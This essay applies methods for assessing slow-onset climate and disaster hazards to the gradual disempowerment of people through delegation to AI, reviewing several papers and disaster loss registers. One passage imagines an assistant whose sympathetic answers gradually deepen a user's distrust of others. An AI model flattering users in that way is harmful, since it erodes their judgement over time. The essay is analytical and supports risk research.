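# Slow-onset hazards in disaster and climate assessment as a precedent for structural AI risk

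## Slow-onset and sudden-onset hazards

A slow-onset hazard builds over months to centuries, with no clear start or end. Sea-level rise and desertification are the standard examples. A sudden-onset hazard, such as a flood or an earthquake, strikes within hours or days. The distinction matters to disaster agencies and climate scientists because their older methods assume an event with a date, a place and an end, and they have had to develop other methods for harm that doesn't fit this pattern. Some researchers expect part of the harm from AI to be gradual too, arising from changes in incentives, institutions and dependence without any single accident or misuse. The methods developed for slow-onset hazards are a possible precedent for assessing this kind of harm, known as structural AI risk.

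### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

In 2016, a working group of government experts settled the United Nations' disaster vocabulary. It defined a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm to people, property, the economy or the environment. One example is a storm surge, which is seawater that a cyclone drives ashore. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, explicitly includes gradual change. In its *Glossary* (2024), a hazard may be a physical "event or trend". The word "physical" would exclude a purely economic or institutional trend. The working group's definition would not, although the group did exclude armed conflict and social unrest.

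Exposure is the presence of people or assets where a hazard can reach them. *Slow-onset Processes and Resulting Loss and Damage* (Schäfer, Jorks and colleagues, 2021), a study for the environmental organisation Germanwatch, cites an estimate that by 2050 about 300 million people will live on coastal land below the projected level of annual floods.

Vulnerability covers the conditions that make exposed people or things more likely to suffer harm. *Quantifying Risk Before Disasters Occur* (Di Mauro, 2014) shows a lone house still standing in Gilchrist, Texas, after Hurricane Ike devastated the area in 2008. Its builders had learned from an earlier hurricane, raised the ground and designed the house for winds of up to 209 km per hour. The neighbouring houses were exposed to the same storm but were weaker.

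Risk arises when a hazard meets people or things that are exposed and vulnerable. The UN defines it more exactly as the potential loss in a specific period, determined probabilistically from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity (the resources people have to cope). Schäfer and colleagues report an official estimate that 80% of the territory of Saint-Louis, a coastal city in Senegal, will be at risk of flooding by 2080 and that 150,000 people will have to move. The same flooding on an uninhabited sandbank would still be a hazard, but it would pose hardly any risk because so little would be exposed.

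### The event-based model

An event-based risk model lists discrete events and gives each a frequency and a consequence. Governments use such models to design flood defences, budget for disasters, and compare the cost of a measure with the losses it would prevent.

Di Mauro, who wrote for the UN disaster office, describes how modellers estimate losses. They first generate a set of events that could strike the area, including some that no record contains, because records are short and a rare disaster may not have happened yet. PreventionWeb, an information site on disaster risk, puts the number of events in the thousands. The modellers assign each event a yearly frequency, then map the location and replacement value of each exposed building, road or field. A vulnerability function converts the local strength of the hazard, such as the depth of water at a house, into a share of the value lost.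 The modellers apply it to every asset to calculate the loss from each event.

Two summaries come out of this. The expected annual loss is the sum, over all events, of frequency times loss. The loss exceedance curve gives, for any amount *x*, how often per year losses exceed it:

r(x) = Σ f(eᵢ) · R(X > x | eᵢ)

Here f(eᵢ) is the yearly frequency of event i, and R is the probability that the loss X exceeds *x* if that event occurs. The table below applies both to a small coastal town. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and each event has a fixed loss, so R is always 0 or 1.

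| Event | Frequency per year | Loss ($ million) | Frequency × loss ($ million per year) | Frequency of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flood | 0.100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.124 (about once in 8 years) |
| Large flood | 0.020 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.024 (about once in 42 years) |
| Extreme surge | 0.004 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.004 (once in 250 years) |
| Expected annual loss | | | 1.2 | |

The last column gives the exceedance curve in three steps, and the area under the curve is again the expected annual loss: 2 × 0.124 + 18 × 0.024 + 130 × 0.004 = 1.2. "Once in 250 years" is a return period, the inverse of the yearly frequency. Di Mauro stresses that it means a 0.4% chance in any given year, not that the event happens at regular intervals.

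The formula can also account for uncertainty about how much loss a given event would cause. Suppose the large flood has a 30% chance of costing more than $50 million. It contributes 0.3 × 0.020 = 0.006 to the annual frequency of losses above that amount, and the extreme surge contributes its full 0.004. The total is 0.01, or once in 100 years. The *Methodology*, the current guide from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), would call $50 million the town's 1-in-100-year "probable maximum loss".

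Half of the expected annual loss in the table comes from a surge that most residents will never see, so the figure is not an average of past losses. Similarly, a country can have a high expected earthquake loss without having recorded any earthquake loss in a century (PreventionWeb 2013). The model also works for small harms, including those from the frequent, mild hazards that the UN classes as "extensive risk". But it only works for events that can be counted, that can recur at a rate someone can estimate, and whose losses are complete at some point.

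### Sea-level rise in the same table

A fourth row could cover sea-level rise. If, again with invented numbers, the town will permanently lose land and buildings worth $400 million to the sea over the next 80 years, that figure goes in the loss column. The frequency column is harder to fill because sea-level rise does not recur. It is happening once, has already begun, and is nearly certain to continue.

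An analyst who enters a frequency of 1, because the rise is certain, gets an expected annual loss of $400 million, which counts the same land as lost again every year. Entering 1/80 gives a sensible average of $5 million a year, but that frequency describes an event that may or may not happen. It implies a 1.25% chance that the town loses the whole $400 million next year and about a 37% chance that it loses nothing in all 80 years, neither of which is possible with a gradual rise.

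The analyst can also enter a certain loss of $5 million every year. This produces no absurd result, but the row no longer contains any information about risk. It becomes a depreciation schedule, and a poor one, since neither the water nor the damage increases by the same amount each year. *Slow onset events* (2012), a technical paper from the secretariat of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), reports that the global average sea level rose by about 1.7 mm a year between 1950 and 2009, and by about 3.3 mm a year in the satellite record from 1993 to 2009. Damage may be slight for decades and then jump when the water tops a sea wall.

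The missing end date also makes any cost estimate depend on the year in which the analyst stops counting. Assessors can add up the cost of a flood after the water recedes. Schäfer and colleagues cite a 2019 IPCC projection that the sea will be 0.43 to 0.84 metres above its 1986–2005 average by 2100, depending on emissions, but it will keep rising for centuries after that. A later cutoff year would therefore give a figure larger than $400 million for the same hazard.

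The model can still be used if its rows list scenarios instead of events. For example, one row could be a slow rise with a 60% chance and a loss of $300 million by the end of the period, and the other a fast rise with a 40% chance and a loss of $550 million. The expected loss is then 180 + 220 = $400 million, and the spread between the two losses shows the uncertainty. Climate assessments also use scenarios. However, the 60% and the 40% are judgements about a single future rather than frequencies. They depend partly on how much the world will emit, and they cannot be checked against any record of past floods.

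### The Cancun list and the word "event"

The vocabulary of events survived in climate diplomacy all the same. At Cancun in 2010, the governments that are parties to the climate treaty recognised a need to reduce the harm from "extreme weather events and slow onset events". A footnote in the decision, UNFCCC (2010), names eight of the latter:

- sea-level rise
- increasing temperatures
- ocean acidification, which follows from the carbon dioxide that seawater absorbs
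- the retreat of glaciers, with its related impacts
- salinization, the build-up of salt in soil or water
- degradation of land and forests
- loss of biodiversity
- desertification, which is land degradation in dry regions

Stabinsky and Hoffmaister (2012) soon objected to the word "events". In *Loss and damage*, a briefing by the non-governmental Third World Network for a regional meeting on the subject, they put the word in quotation marks and proposed "processes", "hazards" or "impacts" instead. Schäfer and colleagues agree and avoid the word because it suggests a single occurrence at an identifiable time. The treaty secretariat kept the official term in the title of its technical paper, but defined slow-onset events as ones that "evolve gradually from incremental changes" over many years, or from recurring events that become more frequent or intense.

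The eight listed hazards cause one another. Higher temperatures melt glaciers, and both the warming and the melting raise sea levels. The rising sea pushes salt into coastal soil, which degrades the land. Adding up separate loss estimates for each hazard would therefore count the same ruined field several times.

Drought is missing from the Cancun list. The footnote begins with "including", so the governments did not rule it out, but the omission differs from disaster practice. The UN terminology lists drought first among its examples of slow-onset disasters, and the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid treats it as a slow-onset emergency. Schäfer and colleagues also leave drought out of the slow-onset category, treating it as a spell of extreme weather that typically lasts a season.

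Both classifications are defensible, because "slow onset" usually describes hazards that are both slow and unbounded, and drought is only slow. A drought mostly builds over months, with no obvious first day. But it ends, and another may follow, so an analyst can estimate how often droughts of a given severity occur and enter them in the event table. Sea-level rise did not fit the table above because it is unbounded as well as slow.

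Drought can also stop being temporary. The IPCC defines it as an exceptional period of water shortage, which implies a normal state to compare it with. Stabinsky and Hoffmaister point to model results in which extreme drought becomes the usual condition of southern Mexico by the end of the century. They argue that "drought" would then be the wrong word, because the climate would have shifted and there would be no wetter normal to return to.

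### Between slow and sudden

Schäfer and colleagues place slow-onset processes and sudden-onset events on a continuum. Drought alone spans much of it, from flash droughts, in which heat and wind dry out soil within weeks when rain fails, to the drying of a whole region, which can take decades.

Slow and sudden hazards also interact. The water level during a coastal storm is the sum of the long-term change in sea level, the tide and the surge, so a surge of the same size reaches further inland each decade. In the invented table, suppose that the higher sea makes the large flood five times as frequent and leaves the other rows unchanged. The expected loss from the large flood rises from $0.4 million to $2 million a year, which raises the town's total expected annual loss from $1.2 million to $2.8 million, although no storm has become stronger. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study of sites on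 the US coasts, which found that floods with a 1% chance per year today would on average become 25 times as frequent by 2050 under a moderate scenario, or about one every four years. In Charleston and New York, moderate floods had the largest proportional increase in frequency, whereas in Seattle rare, extreme floods did.

A sudden shock can also complete a slow change. According to a study cited by the UNFCCC secretariat, the sea in Florida had risen to a critical level without transforming the upland forests and freshwater wetlands behind the coast. Then a single storm surge turned them into a landscape dominated by mangroves. In a record organised by event, that loss would be attributed to the storm.

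These interactions suggest a way to keep the event-based model, which is to treat slow-onset processes as drivers of other hazards. The UN terminology in effect does this. It describes each hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, a description that fits sea-level rise badly. The working group remarked that sea-level rise, soil degradation, deforestation and salinization may be called drivers of hazard and risk "rather than hazards in themselves". An assessment does not need to list a driver separately, since the driver's effects are included in the figures for other hazards.

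Modelling sea-level rise only as a driver of floods works well for flood damage, but it leaves out the harm that sea-level rise does without a flood. Stabinsky and Hoffmaister quote a report that salt has moved more than 100 km inland along the coast of Bangladesh, into ponds, groundwater and fields. Wells can turn brackish and land can be permanently submerged without a storm, and such a model would count those losses as zero. How much this matters depends on the share of the total harm that comes from events, which has to be determined case by case.

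### How the distinction entered policy

Schäfer and colleagues trace the climate side of the distinction to the Bali Action Plan of 2007, which divided the direct impacts of climate change into "acute" and "chronic". In 2010, governments meeting in Cancun adopted the list of eight slow-onset events and a work programme on loss and damage, the negotiators' term for harm from climate change that mitigation and adaptation have not prevented. In the same decision they matched different remedies to the two kinds of hazard, asking for views on an insurance facility for severe weather and on "rehabilitation measures" for slow-onset events. In 2013 they set up the Warsaw International Mechanism to address loss and damage from both extreme and slow-onset events in particularly vulnerable developing countries, and they later added a dedicated fund.

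The Hyogo Framework, the UN's disaster plan for 2005 to 2015, defined a hazard as a potentially damaging physical event, phenomenon or human activity, and added that hazards could include "latent conditions that may represent future threats". Its successor, the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015), explicitly applies to both sudden and slow-onset disasters. It states that small recurring disasters and slow-onset disasters make up a high percentage of all losses. It gives no figure, and disaster databases are poorly suited to producing one because they record losses under dated events. A footnote leaves climate change issues within the mandate of the climate treaty, so responsibility for problems such as sea-level rise is split between two sets of institutions.

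Slow-onset hazards are formally recognised, but Schäfer and colleagues judge that the politics of loss and damage still centres on extreme weather. The scientific literature looks more balanced. In a 2014 IPCC report, they counted 2,192 mentions of slow-onset processes and 2,143 of extreme weather, although they searched for nine kinds of process and only four kinds of extreme. IPCC reports since 2007 have used 13 different terms for slow-onset phenomena, mostly without defining them. An expert group on slow-onset events has met under the Warsaw mechanism since 2021. The UNFCCC's *Slow Onset Events* page lists the group's current technical focus as desertification, glacial retreat and sea-level rise, three of the original eight slow-onset events. The group's guide to sea-level rise appeared in February 2025.

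## Harm that accumulates from delegation to AI

Delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person or institution would otherwise handle. Examples include a company letting a model screen job applicants and a student having one plan an essay. Most delegation does little harm, and much of it is useful, but several researchers expect widespread delegation to erode people's influence over their own societies.

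### Societies that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. The first is deliberate control, which people exercise by voting, going on strike and boycotting companies. The second, which may matter more, is that none of these systems could run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

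The economy is the simplest case. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms pay people because they need their work, and they produce coffee because the people who earn those wages want to buy it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and one that depends on human soldiers has to consider that they may refuse an order. Even harmful ideologies were limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers lost the only people who could spread it.

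AI could remove the need for people because it could compete in nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left workers to move into others. Firms that delegate more would gain on rivals that keep people in charge, because AI systems work around the clock, cost little to copy and incur no payroll taxes. Expecting automation can also encourage it. If young people stop training as translators because they expect machines to do the work, firms will have fewer translators to hire and more reason to automate. Deliberate control also weakens, because workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer can do without them.

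The closest historical parallel that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil revenue or other external income. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could end up in the same position. But the parallel only partly supports their argument. Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive government, although it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its workers. No country has yet been able to do without its people's work.

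People's loss of influence in one domain then adds to their losses in the others. An AI company can spend its profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which can raise its profits further. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one domain to correct another, as when a state regulates a market, may only shift the burden between them. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue.

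In the milder form of this outcome, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems put these to more profitable use. Absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

An assessor might easily miss the milder form, because GDP would be growing and public services might be improving. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they concede that many social systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in AI conversations, which is a much narrower question than how much influence a whole population has.

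### Small disruptions that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fake media have polluted public debate, hackers can get into networked household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

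An event table would attribute all of this to the cyberattack, just as it would attribute the loss of Florida's coastal forests to one storm surge. A more resilient society might have survived the same attack. In this scenario, an analyst could keep the event-based model and treat the slow erosion as a driver that makes later events more damaging. That would not work for the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which can reach its conclusion without any triggering event.

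Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of harms from AI to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. The comparison explains how many acts that look harmless can have a serious result that nobody intended. It is less helpful for measurement. Scientists can add up emissions from every country because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, but a fake video, a lost job and a hacked refrigerator have no common unit. They accumulate into a larger harm only if they aggravate each other or weaken the same institution, and researchers would have to show this for each combination.

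Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and she calls for monitoring thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. But she leaves open where the thresholds lie and how to validate a model of the interactions. Her reply is a good reason to attempt such monitoring but does not show that it can succeed.

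In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) examine social media, a technology with a longer record. Checks on individual posts miss part of a feed's effect, which depends on what users see repeatedly and in what order. In one study the paper cites, people whose expressions of moral outrage won approval became more likely to express outrage later. Choice and exposure can also form a spiral in which people select content that suits their views, the content shifts those views, and the new views guide the next selection.

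Chatbots could strengthen this loop because they fit each answer to what the user has just said and may retain it for the next session. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and would pass a safety check, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider other explanations.

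Researchers have used the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harm that accumulates from delegation to AI, and they give three reasons for it. No single striking event draws attention to the harm. Its causes are also hard to separate. For example, a user who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may have started using it because they were already isolated. Finally, the harm is hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline from which to measure change. Slow-onset hazards pose the same three difficulties.

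The evidence of harm is still thin and mixed. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, three weeks of repeated interaction with an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. A four-week trial assigned participants to different types of chatbot use and found no significant effects of those types. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. Another study found that AI companions relieved loneliness, at least temporarily.

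Averages can also hide differences between people. Among adolescents, social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others and almost no difference for the rest. Li and colleagues therefore treat accumulative harm from repeated use as a hypothesis to test. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to institutions over decades, and studies of individuals over a few weeks cannot show this.

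### Gradual disempowerment as an event

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six AI risks using the same three fields: hazard, event and consequence. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For gradual loss of control, which Chin bases on Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is "AI displaces human labour", and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy.

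Chin uses a standard definition under which any change in circumstances counts as an event, so the second entry fits. But the event is hard to date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of a country's work that people do falls steadily from 95% to 60% over 20 years. An analyst who dates the displacement to when the share drops below 80% will place it in the ninth year, and one who prefers 70% will place it in the fifteenth, although nothing in particular happens in either year.

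Displacement on this scale would happen once and take decades, so its frequency is no easier to estimate than that of sea-level rise. Chin's model is qualitative and includes no probabilities for the six risks, so it cannot be used to calculate an expected loss.

The format also leaves out feedback. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people who lose income lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their income. Chin classifies the risk as non-linear and as involving many agents, but the sequence of hazard, event and consequence does not include this loop. The accompanying flowchart leads from lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic needs, so it covers absolute disempowerment but not a prosperous population without influence.

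Chin's historical precedent, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, was also an event. A large sell order set off further selling by trading algorithms, and US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Automated trading had spread gradually over years, but the crash itself was sudden and brief, so it illustrates Kasirzadeh's trigger better than it does a lasting loss of influence.

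Chin acknowledges that the environmental damage from data centres is continuous and has no single triggering event, but still lists the growing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event. The exercise is more useful for finding places to intervene. Chin notes that AI with general capabilities is a largely desirable hazard, which makes it difficult to intervene at the source. Most intervention would then have to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs.

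### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen. He accuses both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adjust. Their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, but societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change. Jedlička identifies several ways societies might do this with AI.

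He starts with how people interpret a technology. They act on what they believe about it, and even a false belief can have consequences. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail. Similarly, workers may turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that poor management caused.

Such beliefs can lead to organised action. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in strikes over AI in the creative industries and in attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

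Institutions and psychology could make disempowerment more uneven. An early decision can bind an industry for a long time, as Britain's railway gauge law of 1846 did. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently that Jedlička thinks uniform worldwide disempowerment is unlikely. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will feel that AI limits their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance. He imagines these differences leading to a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

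Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a case in which the anticipation of a technological turning point disrupts society so strongly that it redirects the technology. This could happen before AI reaches the capabilities that people fear. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it alarmed people into preventing that outcome.

Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh could reply that they do not ignore resistance. Kulveit et al. expect states with advanced AI to be able to predict and shut down unrest. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and her 2040 scenario includes riots. But in both papers resistance is either ineffective or makes the crisis worse, so this reply answers only part of the objection.

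Kulveit and colleagues have a better reply to the historical examples. The Luddites and the Swing rioters did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička admits that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Later labour movements achieved more, but at a time when employers needed their members' work. If AI removes that need, those successes are weak evidence for what workers could achieve afterwards. Competition could also reduce the differences between countries, since one that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind others economically and militarily.

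Despite this reply, Jedlička is still right that people who expect to lose their bargaining power can use it while they have it. The remaining disagreement is about whether enough people will do so in time. That is uncertain, not least because institutions tend to favour visible crises over invisible structural risks, as Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*.

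Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that failed unrest could strengthen the existing order. His critique is a good argument against treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it is compatible with including it as one scenario among several, as climate assessments do with sea-level rise.

### Slow, diffuse and cumulative

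The recent growth of AI use in mathematics is a reason to doubt that "gradual" change will leave time to watch and respond. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described a "sudden shift" in October. The magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

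Some of the increase may come from greater openness about AI, and the August and November figures may not be exactly comparable. But the work itself has also changed. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) report in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They expect profound change in "the years and even months to come" and think mathematicians could not return to the old way of working even if AI progress stopped today.

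A change that takes seven or eight months only just qualifies as slow-onset, and is closer in speed to a drought than to sea-level rise. However, the harm from delegation may develop much more slowly than delegation itself. Quanta's October article includes a warning that, unless mathematicians adapt, there will be "no more math in 50 years". A profession could start delegating within a year and discover the harm only when its experts retire without successors. An assessor therefore has little time to record the original state of the field and may then wait decades for the damage to show.

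Climate hazards are usually slow, diffuse and cumulative. A harm is slow if it takes a long time to become serious. It is diffuse if it has many contributors, none of whom causes much of it alone. It is cumulative if the effects of each contribution persist and add to those of earlier ones. Sea-level rise has all three properties. A leaking tank that poisons groundwater over decades is slow and cumulative, but its owner is easy to identify. Traffic noise is diffuse but hardly accumulates, because it ends when the traffic stops. The AI papers do not separate these properties, so how each applies to delegation must be inferred.

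Many firms, offices and individuals each decide what to delegate to AI, and no single decision has much effect on human influence as a whole. The supply of AI is more concentrated, since a small number of companies develop the leading models. Regulators could never supervise every user, but they might therefore be able to regulate the developers.

It is less certain that harm from delegation accumulates, and much of the argument depends on it. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere once emitted, but a company that delegates its accounting can hire an accountant again the following year. Delegation does lasting harm only if something else has been lost in the meantime, for example if the accountants have retired or the courses that trained them have closed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such losses, and in some models skills do not recover once they fall below a threshold,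 but neither establishes how common lasting losses are. Delegation is probably easier to reverse for some tasks than for others. A firm can go back to booking its own travel within a week, whereas a country that has stopped training surgeons would need many years to replace them.

### A hazard that people choose

Delegation to AI differs from climate hazards mainly in that its benefits and harms are harder to separate. People choose both to burn fossil fuels and to delegate, and they often benefit from doing so. With fossil fuels, the benefit comes from the energy and the harm from the gas, so a household can change the fuel and keep its heating. The benefit of delegation is that a person no longer has to do the task, and the feared loss of influence also comes from people no longer doing it. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement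 as an open research question.

Any indicator of delegation is difficult to interpret because delegation can bring benefits as well as losses. Another ten centimetres of sea-level rise is bad news for almost every coastal town, but a rise of ten percentage points in the share of work delegated to AI could be good or bad, depending on the tasks and on what people do instead. Etingof and Gerovitch find the prospect of so much new mathematics "extremely exciting" and in the next sentence write of a "steep price". An assessor would have to decide which losses count and weigh them against the benefits.

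A firm may delegate to AI under pressure from competitors that already do, and the employees who lose their jobs may have had no say in the decision. A decision to delegate is some evidence that whoever made it benefited, but not evidence of how it affected others. The benefits also make restrictions on delegation hard to maintain because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices.

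## How losses are recorded when there is no single event

Governments and researchers mostly record disaster losses in event registers, adding an entry each time something happens. This suits floods and earthquakes. Climate scientists track slow changes such as sea-level rise mainly through state reports, which give the value of the same quantity at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened. Organisations that collect cases of harm from AI have so far mostly built event registers.

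### How a disaster enters EM-DAT

The main international disaster register is the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. It holds more than 27,000 disasters dating back to 1900. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* require a disaster to meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least ten people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
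- a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency

For older disasters without figures, the staff may also accept a description such as "the worst disaster in a country or region". They publish an entry only after at least two sources confirm that the disaster meets a criterion.

EM-DAT's staff check a list of news agencies, UN bodies, aid organisations and insurers rather than investigating disasters themselves (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, *EM-DAT*). Agence France-Presse contributed figures to 9,366 entries for 2000 to 2023, about three times as many as the next source, the insurance broker Aon. A disaster is therefore much more likely to enter the database if it makes the news or leads to insurance claims.

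The thresholds also exclude some serious losses. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls the numbers 10 and 100 arbitrary. It gives the example of a village of 90 people that loses nine to a lightning strike, copes with help from nearby, and so would not appear in the database.

Governments use similar data to measure their progress under the Sendai Framework. The framework's first target is to lower the average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 below that of 2005–2015. PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators* lists the main indicator for this target as the number of dead and missing people "attributed to disasters" per 100,000 population. Other targets cover the number of people affected, economic losses relative to GDP, and damage to infrastructure and basic services.

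Like the framework, the indicators cover slow-onset disasters, but they count a death only if someone has attributed it to a disaster. Attribution is easy when a person drowns in a flood but much harder when a family goes hungry over three bad harvests.

### What happens to a drought

Drought should be the easiest slow-onset hazard to record, because it has an end. Even so, under the database's documentation, EM-DAT (2023), staff may leave blank the month and day of a drought's start and end. They must enter a start year, and the database reports the drought's damage in that year's prices, even if the losses continued for several more years.

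*Documenting drought-related disasters* (Below, Grover-Kopec and Dilley, 2007) shows how much drought records depend on where one drought ends and the next begins. The paper reviews the database's 807 drought and 76 famine entries for 1900 to 2004. Start and end dates were inconsistent, some losses had been attributed to the wrong cause, and droughts that lasted several years or crossed borders were particularly difficult to record. Applying a single method to all entries reduced the number of droughts by 56% and raised recorded deaths by 20% and economic losses by 35%.

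These corrections would substantially change an event-based risk model. The revised frequency of drought is 0.44 times the old one, while the average economic loss per drought is about three times as high (1.35 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 3.1). Expected annual loss, the product of the two, rises by 35%. An analyst using the old entries would have planned for droughts that were too frequent and far less costly than the revised data show.

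Death counts are harder to correct. If a child weakened by hunger dies of measles, the clinic will probably record measles. EM-DAT acknowledges that it fails to capture drought mortality because its sources miss these indirect deaths. Its records for 2000 to 2023 show more than 1.6 billion people affected by drought but only about 24,000 deaths. Its documentation lists two sources specifically for drought and famine, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, and marks both as no longer in use.

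Below and colleagues found that more than half of all recorded deaths from natural hazards were related to drought. This is partly because the database's staff reclassified most famines as droughts, keeping "famine" as a secondary label, since the database now sorts disasters by the hazard that triggered them. In 2023 the staff removed 14 entries from the main table, including major famines that drought had not primarily caused. The database no longer has a category for these entries, but they remain available in a backup of the older table.

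*The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* (2026), from the UN Statistical Commission, recommends that official statisticians record a slow-onset event and its impacts in every year that it persists. A drought from 2021 to 2023 would appear in three annual tables. This assigns the losses to the right years, but adding up the tables counts the drought three times. If the country also had four floods in those years, the tables would add up to seven disasters, while EM-DAT's approach would give five. The framework asks statisticians to note when an event spans several years, so users can correct the total.

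The framework also lets countries take a drought's boundaries from official declarations by their meteorological authorities. This settles disputes over dates, but a late declaration would leave the first months of losses out of the record. The commission endorsed the framework in March 2026, according to UNDRR's *UN endorses Global Framework to strengthen disaster-related statistics* (2026).

### What happens to sea-level rise

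EM-DAT has no category for sea-level rise. By the end of 2024 it held 86 country records of coastal floods and ten of storm surges, and sea-level rise may have made some of these worse. Glacier retreat also can appear only through its sudden consequences, such as the five recorded floods from glacial lakes. A field that becomes too salty to farm would not appear.

Sea-level rise could in principle meet one of the entry criteria, because a government can declare an emergency or ask for aid at any time. But the entry would reflect a political decision and its date, and staff would still have to file it under another hazard.

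The UN Statistical Commission names sea-level rise as a possible cause of slow-onset disasters. Under its annual rule, a country affected by sea-level rise would record one event every year. That count doesn't show how fast the water is rising or how much damage it does. The losses recorded alongside it would have to show this, but the methods for measuring them still assume an event.

The framework measures lost production by comparing output before and after the event. Sea-level rise is ongoing, so there is no "after" to measure, and the "before" may be decades in the past. The framework also excludes long-term human consequences such as increased poverty, fewer years of schooling and chronic illness, on the grounds that broader social and economic factors often influence them. Excluding them is sensible when the aim is comparable flood statistics, but it leaves out much of the harm that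 a gradual process can do.

The UN is also replacing its older disaster database, DesInventar, with a system that governments can run themselves. UNDRR's *DELTA Resilience* describes a system with no minimum thresholds, in which countries can record slow-onset events as well as sudden ones. They can assess damage to nature, which is often hard to price, by comparing an ecosystem's present extent and condition with a reference level. If a hypothetical mangrove forest shrank from 1,000 hectares to 940, a country could record the loss of 60 hectares without identifying the date it occurred.

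The difficulty then becomes choosing a reference level. UNDRR's *Experts agree on advancing impact assessment of slow-onset events* (2023) describes a workshop where participants listed missing thresholds, baselines, and start and end dates among the main obstacles. Some thought governments could adapt their existing post-disaster assessments, and the organisers planned to test this. Indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals already track some changes in oceans and on land, but UNDRR calls the data scant.

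By October 2026, 35 countries were introducing the new system and another 11 were preparing to. The software reached its test version only in June 2025, so it will take years to produce a long data series on any slow-onset hazard. Schäfer and colleagues cite the shortage of data as one reason why the political debate on loss and damage still focuses on extreme weather.

### Reporting a state

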